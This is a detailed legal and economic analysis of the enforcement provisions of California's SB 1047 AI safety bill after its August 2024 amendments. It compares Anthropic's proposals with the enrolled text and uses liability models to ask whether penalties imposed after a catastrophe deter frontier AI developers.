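The appropriations committee passed the bill on 15 August with many of Anthropic's amendments, including one that abolished the Frontier Model Division. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

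Amodei's first reason was that every developer would have to adopt some safety plan and be honest about it. Some companies still had no plan, others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also expected developers to invest more in the science of reducing risk, and to write better plans if a court could consider a plan's quality after a disaster.

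Amodei had two remaining worries about enforcement before harm. One was that the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction to enforce any part of the bill, which he called "a vector for overreach". Calvin, on the sponsors' side, thought the bar for an injunction was already high, since California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The other worry was audits. The Government Operations Agency, which took over some of the Division's work, would issue nonbinding guidance on safety plans. It would also write binding rules for the auditors that every developer would have to hire. These auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. The state could therefore influence a company's safety plan through its auditor, even though the company could reject the auditor's recommendations. Amodei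 did not expect this to lead to unnecessary enforcement, but thought the wording was ambiguous enough to cause concern.

He also conceded the main criticism of the July proposal, writing that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He suggested adding stronger incentives, which might include liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a reason to prevent them, or rules on insurance. He still preferred incentives to prescribed rules because he thought developers were better placed than most to know what worked.

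Amodei wrote that a prescriptive framework like those in the aerospace and car industries might make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". But in the same letter he forecast that serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology could become possible in as little as one to three years. Counting from August 2024, the danger might have begun in the second half of 2025, a year before the earliest date for prescriptive rules, and liability would have had to cover the period in between.

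The forecast is also a reason to have kept some version of the Division. An agency needs time to hire specialists and learn how developers work, so a state that expects to write detailed rules in 2026 or 2027 should start earlier. The Division could have spent those years collecting protocols and test results without a role in penalties. Amodei suggested that California could instead draw on federal expertise, especially the guidance he expected from the AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he was proposing that the federal government have the power to block risky training runs.

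### The skipped test under Anthropic's proposal

Under Anthropic's July proposal, the attorney general could still have sought a penalty from the developer that skipped its promised biological weapons test, because the company had failed to implement its plan. Anthropic did not ask to change the maximum penalties, so the limit for a first violation would have stayed at $20 million.

The state would have been less likely to find out about the breach, because Anthropic wanted to remove the references to perjury and abolish the Division, which was to receive the company's sworn certificate. The case would then have depended much more on the employee who went to the attorney general. Anthropic's narrower whistleblower protection would have covered that employee, because the report concerned a breach of the company's plan.

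Withdrawing the model would have been at least as hard as under the earlier drafts, because the imminent risk would also have had to be catastrophic.

If an attacker later used the model to make a weapon, Anthropic's liability clause would not have clearly applied. The clause concerned defects in the plan, and this plan called for the right test. The victims would have had to rely on the ordinary duty of reasonable care, with the company's failure to follow its plan as evidence that it had breached that duty. They would also have had to show that the test would have revealed the danger.

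The company could have avoided the penalty by publishing a revised protocol without the test the day before release, since it decided what the protocol contained. Under the July text, the attorney general could then have argued that the new protocol no longer gave reasonable assurance against catastrophe, but under Anthropic's proposal there would have been no violation to penalize.

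## August 2024: what the amended bill took away and what it left

Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 in the appropriations committee on 15 August reversed the arrangement the bill had kept since the spring. The attorney general could now seek the large fines only if there was harm or imminent danger, but could ask for an injunction over any violation.

Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Christian Grose, a political scientist, told the newspaper that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. LegiScan lists the amended text under 19 August and a further revision under 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it a day later.

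### The enforcement clause, remedy by remedy

The opening of section 22606 in the California Legislature's enrolled text lets the attorney general bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and does not mention harm. The conditions come later and apply to particular remedies.

The main penalty for developers remained up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. But the state could now recover it only if the violation caused death or bodily harm to another human, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". As in the June and July drafts, penalties did not apply to violations before 2026.

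The clause then lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" without conditions. Declaratory relief is a court's formal statement of the parties' legal position, for example that a company has broken the law. It does not order anyone to act, but it would have been useful to victims who later sued the company.

The enrolled text also no longer mentioned orders to delete a model or shut it down. A court could presumably still have made such an order, as an injunction or under the last item in the list, "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". But the state's lawyers would have had to justify it without a statute that named it.

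The clause still allowed damages, but punitive damages now had to meet the Civil Code's ordinary test, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The state could also recover its legal costs, which the April text had not listed.

| Remedy | 16 April text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Main civil penalty for a developer | Any violation | Only with harm to a person or property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
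| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of development cost without labour; 30 percent for later violations | 10 percent of computing cost; 30 percent for later violations |
| Injunction | Only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Any violation |
| Declaratory relief | Not listed | Any violation |
| Deletion of the model | Listed, with the same condition as injunctions | Not listed; possible as an injunction or other relief |
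| Full shutdown | Listed as "other relief", with no express condition | Not listed; possible as an injunction or other relief |
| Damages | For "persons aggrieved", including punitive damages | Listed; punitive damages under the Civil Code's test |
| Penalties for computing providers and auditors | No separate scale | Up to $10 million in total for related violations, with no need for harm |
| State's legal costs | Not listed | Recoverable |

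### The fines that did not need harm

The state could still seek some fines without showing harm, though mostly from someone other than the developer. Companies that operate large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down. A company that broke these rules could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Auditors who broke the auditing rules intentionally or recklessly also faced penalties. A developer that silenced or punished a whistleblower could owe a Labor Code penalty, then up to $10,000 per violation.

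Legislators drafted this part carelessly. It singles out auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the auditing rules, but paragraph (6) is the developer's duty to publish the audit report. The ban on false statements by auditors is in paragraph (7). The error would probably not have helped a dishonest auditor, because a knowing falsehood is also an intentional violation, which the clause covers separately. How much an auditor could have owed is less clear, because the $50,000 limit refers only to the section on computing clusters. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, also gives $50,000 as the figure for auditors and for violations of the whistleblower rules, though the enrolled text refers to the Labor Code for whistleblower violations.

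California's Unfair Competition Law may have offered another way to fine a developer. It allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute. SB 1047 stated that it did not limit remedies under existing law. The attorney general could therefore have argued for small penalties when a company ignored its own safety plan. The company would have replied that legislators had just decided not to fine developers in that situation, and a judge might well have agreed.

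### Two common misreadings

Tech Policy Press mistakenly reported that the attorney general could sue a developer only after a model had caused harm, and concluded that Wiener had effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which corrected opponents' false claims about the bill, made a similar mistake in stating that the attorney general could sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred".

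Both articles mistook the condition on the large penalty for a condition on suing at all. The attorney general could still have sued a company that had harmed nobody and asked for an injunction, a declaration and legal costs. Calvin's overview for the bill's sponsors listed the limit on civil penalties and the change to injunctions as separate amendments.

The Brookings article also got the size of the harm wrong. The state did not have to wait for a "critical harm," the bill's term for what developers had to prevent, because the penalty clause does not mention it. Suppose a developer skips the cyberattack tests in its protocol, and a criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's network and do $2 million of damage. That is far below the $500 million in the definition of critical harm, but it is harm to property, so the state could have sought the full 10 percent.

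The clause also did not specify whose property had to be involved. If a developer's poor security violated the bill and a thief copied the model's weights, the theft itself would arguably have been enough for a penalty, before anyone outside the company had lost anything.

The state would still have had to show that the violation caused the harm. The developer's duties concerned models that might cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, but the penalty clause refers only to a violation that "causes" harm. In the hospital case, the developer would have argued that the criminal caused the damage. Courts do not always accept that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and the bill existed largely because such crimes were. The state would probably have had more trouble proving that the skipped tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the results.

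Other coverage was closer to the text. The Los Angeles Times correctly described penalties "in the event of imminent threat or harm" but did not mention injunctions. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by IAPP, a trade association for privacy professionals, mentioned injunctions but connected the state's power to sue with "a catastrophic event". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the amendments had narrowed enforcement before harm, and relayed Anthropic's complaint that some such enforcement remained in the rules for auditors.

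Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance". He was thinking of the worries of universities and open-source developers, and may have been right about those. But the amendments changed enforcement substantially, because the largest developers no longer risked fines of tens of millions of dollars for safety failures that had harmed nobody.

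### What "imminent" might have meant

If no harm had occurred, the large penalty would have depended on the meaning of "imminent". The enrolled text defines fifteen terms, including "person" and "model weight", but does not define "imminent", so a judge would have had to take its meaning from ordinary usage or other laws.

"Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. On that reading, the state would have needed evidence that an attack was being prepared or that a model was already behaving dangerously. This would have made the word nearly useless for penalties, because once officials know that a particular group is about to use a model in an attack, the case is an emergency for the police, and fining the developer is less urgent.

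American waste law uses "imminent" more broadly. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act lets the federal government sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company that had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil later tried to make the previous owners pay. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the danger had already gone. It explained that the threat must be present now, although its effects may come later. Buried chemicals leaking towards a well can meet that test years before anybody falls ill.

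The comparison with the waste law would have only partly helped California's attorney general. That law applies to waste that "may present" a danger, so the government can act while the danger is still uncertain. SB 1047 required a violation that "constitutes" an imminent risk or threat, which seems to mean the state would have had to prove that the danger was real.

Federal workplace safety law takes a third approach, treating a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Imminence then depends on how quickly the state can act. If a developer publishes a model's weights, they cannot be recalled, so a serious danger in the model would be imminent from the first day. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model, a court can order it shut off. The attorney general's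 new power to seek injunctions could then have been an argument against a penalty, because a danger that an injunction can remove in time is not imminent in this sense.

The bill requires developers to report safety incidents, which it defines as incidents that "demonstrably increase[] the risk of a critical harm". Legislators did not use that phrase in the penalty clause, so a judge would probably have concluded that an imminent threat had to be more serious than a reportable incident.

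California legislators used "imminent" again in SB 53, where less depends on its exact meaning. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, shortened to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A company that isn't sure whether a threat is imminent can report early and lose little by doing so. Under SB 1047, whether a company owed $20 million could have depended on the word, so its lawyers would have argued for the narrowest meaning.

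The different meanings matter most when a company knows that its model is dangerous. Suppose it runs its biological weapons test, finds that the model gives a novice working instructions, and releases it anyway, with no known attacker. The company might face no penalty under the ordinary meaning, but it probably would under the waste-law meaning, because the danger already exists. The waste-law meaning seems better for a bill about preventing catastrophes, but legislators could have settled the matter with one more definition.

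### How hard it would have been to get an injunction

If Calvin was right that California courts grant injunctions only against threatened irreparable injury, the August amendments would have indirectly restored a condition much like the old one. He described the bar for an injunction as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

It is a fair description of many private lawsuits, but it understates what the state can do when a statute authorises injunctions. Even the general grounds for an injunction in California's Code of Civil Procedure are wider than irreparable injury. For example, the 2007 text on Justia also allows an injunction when money would not be adequate relief.

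The leading case on government injunctions concerns Superstition Hills, a 640-acre waste site that IT Corporation began operating in December 1980 under a permit from Imperial County. The county believed that the permit covered only waste from geothermal plants and pesticide use. Its planning director looked at two months of deliveries and found that about 66 percent came from other industries. The county asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. The company objected that the trial judge had granted one without weighing the hardship to each side.

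Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, upheld the order and set out how courts should decide such cases:

1. The government shows that it will probably win at trial, under a law that specifically provides for injunctions.
2. The court then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.
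3. The defendant can answer the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it does, the court compares the actual harm to each side and considers how certain the government is to win.

According to the opinion, legislators who ban an activity have already judged it to be against the public interest. If they also authorise injunctions, they have decided that the activity will do significant public harm and that an injunction may be the best protection. The government therefore does not have to prove the harm in each case.

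Section 22606 allowed injunctions against violations of SB 1047, so the attorney general would have had a strong argument for the presumption. Calvin's threatened injury would then have mattered mainly as something for the company to disprove. The company could have objected that the ruling concerned a zoning ordinance, but courts have since applied the presumption more widely. The California Court of Appeal restated it in a case the state brought under its tobacco laws.

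An order to run a safety test makes a company do something, unlike the order against IT Corporation, which stopped it from doing something. California sought an order to act when it accused Uber and Lyft of misclassifying their drivers. The appeal court held that the presumption applies to such orders too, according to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. But it also held that appeal courts examine these orders more closely, and that a judge should grant one only if the right to it is clearly established. The state met that standard because it had shown much more than a reasonable probability of winning. The judges also noted that the companies had wasted almost two years in which they could have complied.

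The presumption applies only once the state has shown that it will probably win. Injunctions would therefore have been easiest to get when a protocol or test was missing, and much harder to get when the company had followed a plan that the state thought inadequate.

The type of order would also have mattered. A company could hardly claim that running a test it had promised would do it grave harm, whereas an order to take its main model offline could cost it most of its revenue. IT Corporation's "substantial economic loss" was not enough, but the company could still take geothermal and pesticide waste while the order lasted. An AI company with one important product would have had a better argument that it faced grave harm.

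Even a successful case could have been slow. Imperial County filed its claim in February 1981, and the trial judge issued the injunction in August, after nine days of hearings over three months. A model sold for six months without its safety test would have had time to do a great deal of damage.

### Further than Anthropic on fines, less far on injunctions

On fines, Anthropic got more than it had requested in July. It had been willing to let the state penalise a company that published no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, but the enrolled text allowed the main penalty for these only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Brookings was only roughly right to describe the change as one Anthropic had requested.

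Anthropic got less than it asked for on injunctions. The enrolled text let the attorney general ask a court to enforce any duty in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. A judge could in principle have ordered a company to improve a plan it was faithfully following, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent.

In its second letter, Anthropic objected that the attorney general "retains" authority to enforce the whole bill by injunction before harm, but called this substantially narrower than the previous enforcement. That is true if the comparison includes fines, but wrong for injunctions alone, because the amendments had widened the power to seek them. Anthropic's proposal had helped start the negotiation in which the state gained this power.

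The exchange made some sense. A wrongful fine for a poor plan punishes a company for guessing wrong about an unsettled science, while an order to improve the plan only makes the company change course, and it can argue its case to a judge first. This answers much of Anthropic's objection to officials enforcing standards that do not exist yet. But it works badly against companies that deliberately break a clear promise, and Anthropic's own proposal was tougher on them.

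Anthropic also failed to get most of the smaller changes it wanted to how the state would get information. In its second letter, it complained that the reporting deadline was still too short, the whistleblower protections were too broad, and the rules for computing providers were still in the bill. An employee could still go to the attorney general about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. The amended bill dropped the perjury penalty, but Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the companies' statements.

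### The skipped test under the enrolled text

If the developer in the hypothetical case releases its model in 2026 without the promised biological weapons test, it breaks the duty to implement its protocol as written. If it has also done no other assessment of the model's capabilities, it breaks a separate duty to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm.

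The state could have found out about the skipped test from the employee, the signed statement of compliance due within 30 days of release, or the outside auditor. If the auditor deliberately left the missing test out of its report, the state could have fined the auditor straight away. It could also have fined the developer for dismissing the employee. It could have sought the main penalty for skipping the test only if doing so constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

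If skipping a test had created an imminent threat, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, the same as in the July draft. But the best evidence of that threat would have had to come from the skipped test.

The new power to seek injunctions would have been most valuable here. The attorney general could have shown a judge that the protocol called for a test and that the result was missing, then asked for an order to carry out the test. The attorney general could also have asked the judge to suspend access to the model until the company had finished. The company would have fought a suspension harder than an order to test, because it would have lost sales.

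If the company disobeyed, it would have been in contempt of court. When a person refuses to do something a court has ordered, California law allows a judge to jail them until they do it, provided they are still able to. It seems very unlikely that a judge would jail an executive over a safety test, but few companies would want to take that risk.

If the test had shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon, and the company had kept selling it, the state would finally have had evidence of a present and serious threat. The company would also have been violating the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could then have returned to court to seek the penalty and an order to withdraw the model.

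Rewriting the protocol the day before release would have helped a company less than it would have under Anthropic's proposal. The company would have avoided breaking its plan, but it would still have had to assess the model's dangers and take reasonable care in choosing its tests. The attorney general could have challenged the weaker plan, but only by seeking an injunction.

A company tempted to skip the test could have predicted that it would save the cost of the test and release its model sooner if nobody noticed. If someone noticed before any harm occurred, the most likely result was an order to run the test it had promised and pay the state's legal costs.

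## Can a penalty after a catastrophe deter one?

Anthropic argued that liability would give companies "skin in the game", because a developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe will spend money to prevent one. The enrolled text of SB 1047 relied on the same prediction, since the state could no longer seek a large fine for a safety failure unless there was harm or an imminent threat. Economists have studied since the 1980s whether expecting to pay for harm makes people more careful, and they can say fairly precisely when it does not.

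### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm and safety rules set in advance. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risk better than officials do, because each company can choose its own precautions. They also tend to cost less to run. But they deter a company too little if it could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if it would probably never be sued. Shavell concluded that lawsuits suit ordinary accidents, while safety rules should constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

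Like Anthropic's argument about immature standards, the argument that enforcement after harm costs less has some force. A court applying negligence law examines a company's conduct only if harm has occurred, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model how this saves money. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the state would not save much by checking them only after harm.

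The other two considerations count against relying on lawsuits here. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and the victims might never get a judgment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that neither liability nor regulation normally reduces risk enough on its own. Regulators know too little, and injurers can run out of money or escape suit, so it is usually best to use both. Anthropic's proposal also combined the two, letting the state act against companies that broke their plans or lied about them. It relied mostly on liability, though, and how well liability works depends on the sums involved.

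### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full amount a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost them $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000, because they lose everything either way. He gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

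A simplified version of his model, with a fine added, gives a rule for when a company that cares only about money will take a precaution:

(fall in accident probability) × q × min(H, A) + d × F ≥ c

The letters stand for:

- c, the cost of the precaution;
- H, the harm an accident would do;
- A, the company's assets;
- q, the chance that a court holds the company liable after an accident;
- F, a pre-harm fine for leaving the precaution out;
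- d, the chance that the company has to pay that fine.

The expression min(H, A) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a precaution that halves a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would do $400 billion of harm. The risk falls by half a percentage point, which reduces the expected harm by $2 billion. That is twenty times what the precaution costs, so the company ought to take it.

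By contrast, a company with $5 billion could lose only that amount, even if a court were certain to hold it liable. Half a percent of $5 billion is $25 million, so the company is better off keeping its $100 million and accepting the risk. It would make the same choice if the catastrophe cost $4 trillion. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once damages would bankrupt an AI company, it has no financial reason to care about further harm.

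A pre-harm fine of $25 million does not change the company's decision. Even if the state is certain to catch the violation, skipping the precaution costs the company an expected $50 million, half the cost of taking it. The fine would have to be $75 million to make the two costs equal, or $300 million if the state caught only one violation in four. Imposing a penalty before harm occurs avoids the problem of unpayable damages, but the penalty must still be large enough to deter. A company may see a small fine as a reasonable price for permission to skip the precaution.

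The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under the negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so taking the precaution removes its entire 1 percent risk of losing its assets, instead of half that risk. That is worth $50 million to the company with $5 billion, still too little to make it take the precaution. It would do so if it had $10 billion, compared with $20 billion under strict liability.

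Shavell showed that, in general, a company that might go bankrupt has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, provided that courts can reliably tell whether it was careful. This is a problem for people who want strict liability for AI, though courts would find it hard to judge whether a frontier AI company was careful.

The same company also has too little reason to hold back a dangerous model. If it releases the model without the precaution, it expects to lose 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so release seems worthwhile to it whenever the expected profit is higher than that. The expected harm to everyone is $4 billion. Releasing a dangerous model may sometimes be worthwhile on balance, since models can bring benefits that their developers aren't paid for, but the company has no reason to work out whether that is true of its own model.

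### What SB 1047's penalties would have done

For the company in the hypothetical case, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was $20 million. If the state could seek this penalty only after a catastrophe, the precaution would save the company an expected half a percent of it, or $100,000, which is too little to influence a decision about spending $100 million. If the damages had already bankrupted the company, the penalty would add no deterrent and would make the state another creditor competing with the victims.

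The deterrent therefore lay in damages, which people could already claim under ordinary negligence law. The bill would mainly have made these claims easier to win. A victim's lawyer could have used the company's published protocol, its test records and the auditor's reports, and a court would have had a list of factors for judging reasonable care. In the model, this raises q but does not affect A.

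The earlier drafts, which allowed fines without harm, would have provided more deterrence, but not always enough. The July text capped the fine for a later violation by this company, worth $5 billion, at $60 million. Added to the $25 million the company already expects to save in damages, that makes $85 million, still short of $100 million. The April text's cap of $75 million would have brought the total to exactly $100 million, but only for a repeat offender that was certain to be caught and to pay the maximum. Because the cap rose with spending on computing power, the fines would have worked better against the largest developers. A company that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for its first violation.

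An injunction doesn't deter in the same way, because a company that is caught mostly has to do what it should have done already. Apart from legal costs, it never pays more by waiting for an order than by taking the precaution at the start. An order gives companies a reason to comply beforehand only if it carries an additional loss, such as a suspension of sales.

### Developers with more to lose

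A company with $5 billion is small by the standards of 2026, when investors value the leading laboratories at hundreds of billions of dollars. Those laboratories have much more reason to be careful, because deterrence depends on everything their owners would lose, including the value of their shares. Victims would probably collect far less than the owners would lose, because much of a laboratory's value lies in its models and staff, and that value could collapse after a catastrophe.

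The table below uses the same precaution, which costs $100 million and halves a 1 percent risk of $400 billion in harm. There is no pre-harm fine.

| What the owners could lose | Chance that a court holds the company liable | Expected saving from the precaution | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Certain | $25 million | No |
| $20 billion | Certain | $100 million | Only just |
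| $300 billion | Certain | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| $300 billion | 20 percent | $300 million | Yes |
| $300 billion | 5 percent | $75 million | No |

Liability therefore deters rich companies much better than critics of Anthropic's proposal sometimes suggested. A laboratory worth $300 billion would take this precaution unless its chance of having to pay fell below about 7 percent.

The laboratory would still skip some worthwhile precautions. Suppose delaying a release for three months to fix problems found in testing would also halve the risk, but would cost $1 billion in lost sales. The benefit to society would be $2 billion, twice the cost. But a laboratory worth $300 billion, with a 20 percent chance of having to pay after a catastrophe, would save only $300 million in expected damages, so it would release on time. The threat of damages is therefore more likely to bring about cheap safety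 work than expensive delays, though the delays may matter most.

A rich group can also reduce what it stands to lose by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. One remedy Shavell lists for the judgment-proof problem is "piercing the corporate veil", which means making shareholders or a parent company pay. SB 1047's April draft contained such a rule for affiliates set up to avoid penalties.

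### Why a catastrophe is a hard case

The chance that a developer would have to pay could easily be low. If an attacker used a model to help make a pathogen and died in the attempt, investigators might never recover the conversations. The attacker might have used several models, and each developer would blame the others. Even with a full record, the victims would usually have to prove that a careful developer would have found the danger and stopped it. A milder form of the problem arises when a professional acts on an AI system's advice and someone is hurt. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses health care to illustrate how hard it is to divide responsibility in that situation.

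If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the government, there would be no court to impose a penalty, so q would be zero and the threat of a fine or damages award would have no effect. The managers would presumably die too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid such a catastrophe, but that fear for their own lives does not come from the law, and it would not restrain someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

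The threat of a lawsuit can only influence managers who believe a catastrophe could happen. Suppose the managers of the $300 billion laboratory estimate the risk at a fifth of its true size and expect a 30 percent chance that a court would hold them liable. Their expected saving falls from $1.5 billion to $90 million, and they don't take the precaution. If they also expect the catastrophe to be five years away and discount future money at 15 percent a year, the saving roughly halves, to $45 million. A fine within months of the violation loses much less to discounting, and managers can expect to be fined even if they don't expect a catastrophe.

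Managers of AI companies may be especially likely to underestimate the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-funded startups. He also cites the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the company leading a race to build a risky product may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout adds that the government might rescue a laboratory that became too important to the economy to fail, so its owners might lose much less than everything.

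Lawsuits would not cover some harms. A company that releases a powerful model early may push its rivals to hurry and take less care. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that courts could not sensibly hold the first company responsible for what its rivals then did.

More troublingly, liability can reward a company for not looking for dangers. A company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, when it could have said it did not know if it had never looked. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Because society depends on developers to discover those risks, he calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and thinks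 that regulation before harm is urgently needed.

His point weakens the strongest part of Anthropic's case, that developers know most about their models, because this is true only if they look. Anthropic would have reduced the problem by letting a court count a poor safety plan against a developer, and a jury would probably also be hard on a company that had made no effort to find out. But a duty to run tests deals with the problem more directly, because it penalizes the failure to look.

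### Smaller accidents, reputation and investors

Smaller accidents may answer some of these objections, because they may come before a catastrophe and companies can pay for them. Suppose that the careless company with $5 billion also runs a 10 percent risk of an accident costing $1 billion, and that the same precaution halves this risk too. The precaution then saves another $50 million in expected damages, for a total of $75 million. If the risk of the smaller accident were 20 percent, the total would be $125 million, and the company would take the precaution without any fine. Smaller accidents could also persuade managers who did not believe in the risk. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in shows that harm far below a catastrophe can lead to litigation.

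Whether penalties for small accidents help deter a catastrophe depends on whether the same precaution prevents both. In cybersecurity it often might, because criminals attempt small break-ins all the time and the safeguards that stop them would also hinder a large one. Testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons is different, because few people try to make them and the first accident could be a pandemic.

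Even if no court holds a developer liable, customers and regulators can abandon it because its model has been linked to thousands of deaths. They don't need proof that the model caused them. But a company with $5 billion can't lose more than that from damage to its reputation, and it already stood to lose that much in court. The threat of reputational damage therefore makes up for a low chance of legal liability at a rich company, but adds little deterrence for a company with few assets.

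Trout finds that market pressure works best on small risks and on accidents that hurt the company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and less well on catastrophes that hurt strangers. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island would also damage the whole AI industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

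Investors also have reason to press for caution. In a catastrophe they would lose their stake in the laboratory, and large funds with shares in thousands of companies would lose elsewhere too. But venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few enormous successes. For them, a 1 percent chance of losing a stake to a catastrophe is small beside the ordinary risk that the business fails.

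### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil proposes redesigning liability so that it can reach catastrophes. He identifies two faults in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. His strict liability rule would correct the first, and his proposal for the second addresses the judgment-proof problem.

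Weil claims in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, which he calls uninsurable risks. Because courts could not collect damages after such a catastrophe, he proposes that they award punitive damages earlier, when a company causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. These damages would reflect the uninsurable risk the company had taken. His goal, he writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

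In the earlier example, the careless company with $5 billion has a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $1 billion. Care halves that chance and also prevents $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. Because care makes the accident only five percentage points less likely, a court would have to award about $40 billion in punitive damages to make the company bear nearly all of that expected harm. The company could pay only $5 billion, but a five-point reduction in the chance of losing it is worth $250 million, well over the $100 million cost of the precaution. So Weil's idea can work even when the company can pay only an eighth of the award, because near misses are more frequent than catastrophes.

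Such an award would face serious practical obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be forty times. California's test of oppression, fraud or malice would also rule out punitive damages in many cases. A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, the kind of judgment about unsettled science that Anthropic did not trust officials to make. Weil hopes that technical researchers can develop ways to make these estimates.

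Companies might also learn to prevent only the small accidents. If the company above could do so for $40 million, with filters that caught clumsy amateurs but missed competent attackers, it would avoid almost all the punitive damages without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepted this point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is related to the catastrophic risk, so that a company gains little by preventing unrelated accidents. This is sensible, but the court would have another difficult thing to measure.

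More importantly, he concedes to the critics in the same article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. A near miss is still harm, so punitive damages would come at trigger 5 instead of trigger 6, but they would come too late if the first harm were the catastrophe.

Weil nevertheless sees liability as the main tool for governing AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that existing negligence law should mostly fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil's system would do a great deal to deter harm where near misses are common and developers are rich, but his critics have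 the better argument about a single sudden catastrophe.

### Raising the chance that a company pays

Other proposals try to make victims more likely to win their claims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says a single failure could do damage that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If that is true, most developers could not absorb it either. Strict liability would help victims win, but it would not increase the developer's ability to pay.

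Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the negligence rule, partly because it can take account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer. He would help victims more narrowly, by letting them take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much like a human criminal or clearly failed to behave as safely as people were entitled to expect. This would help most where a model acted on its own, and less where a terrorist misused a model that followed instructions.

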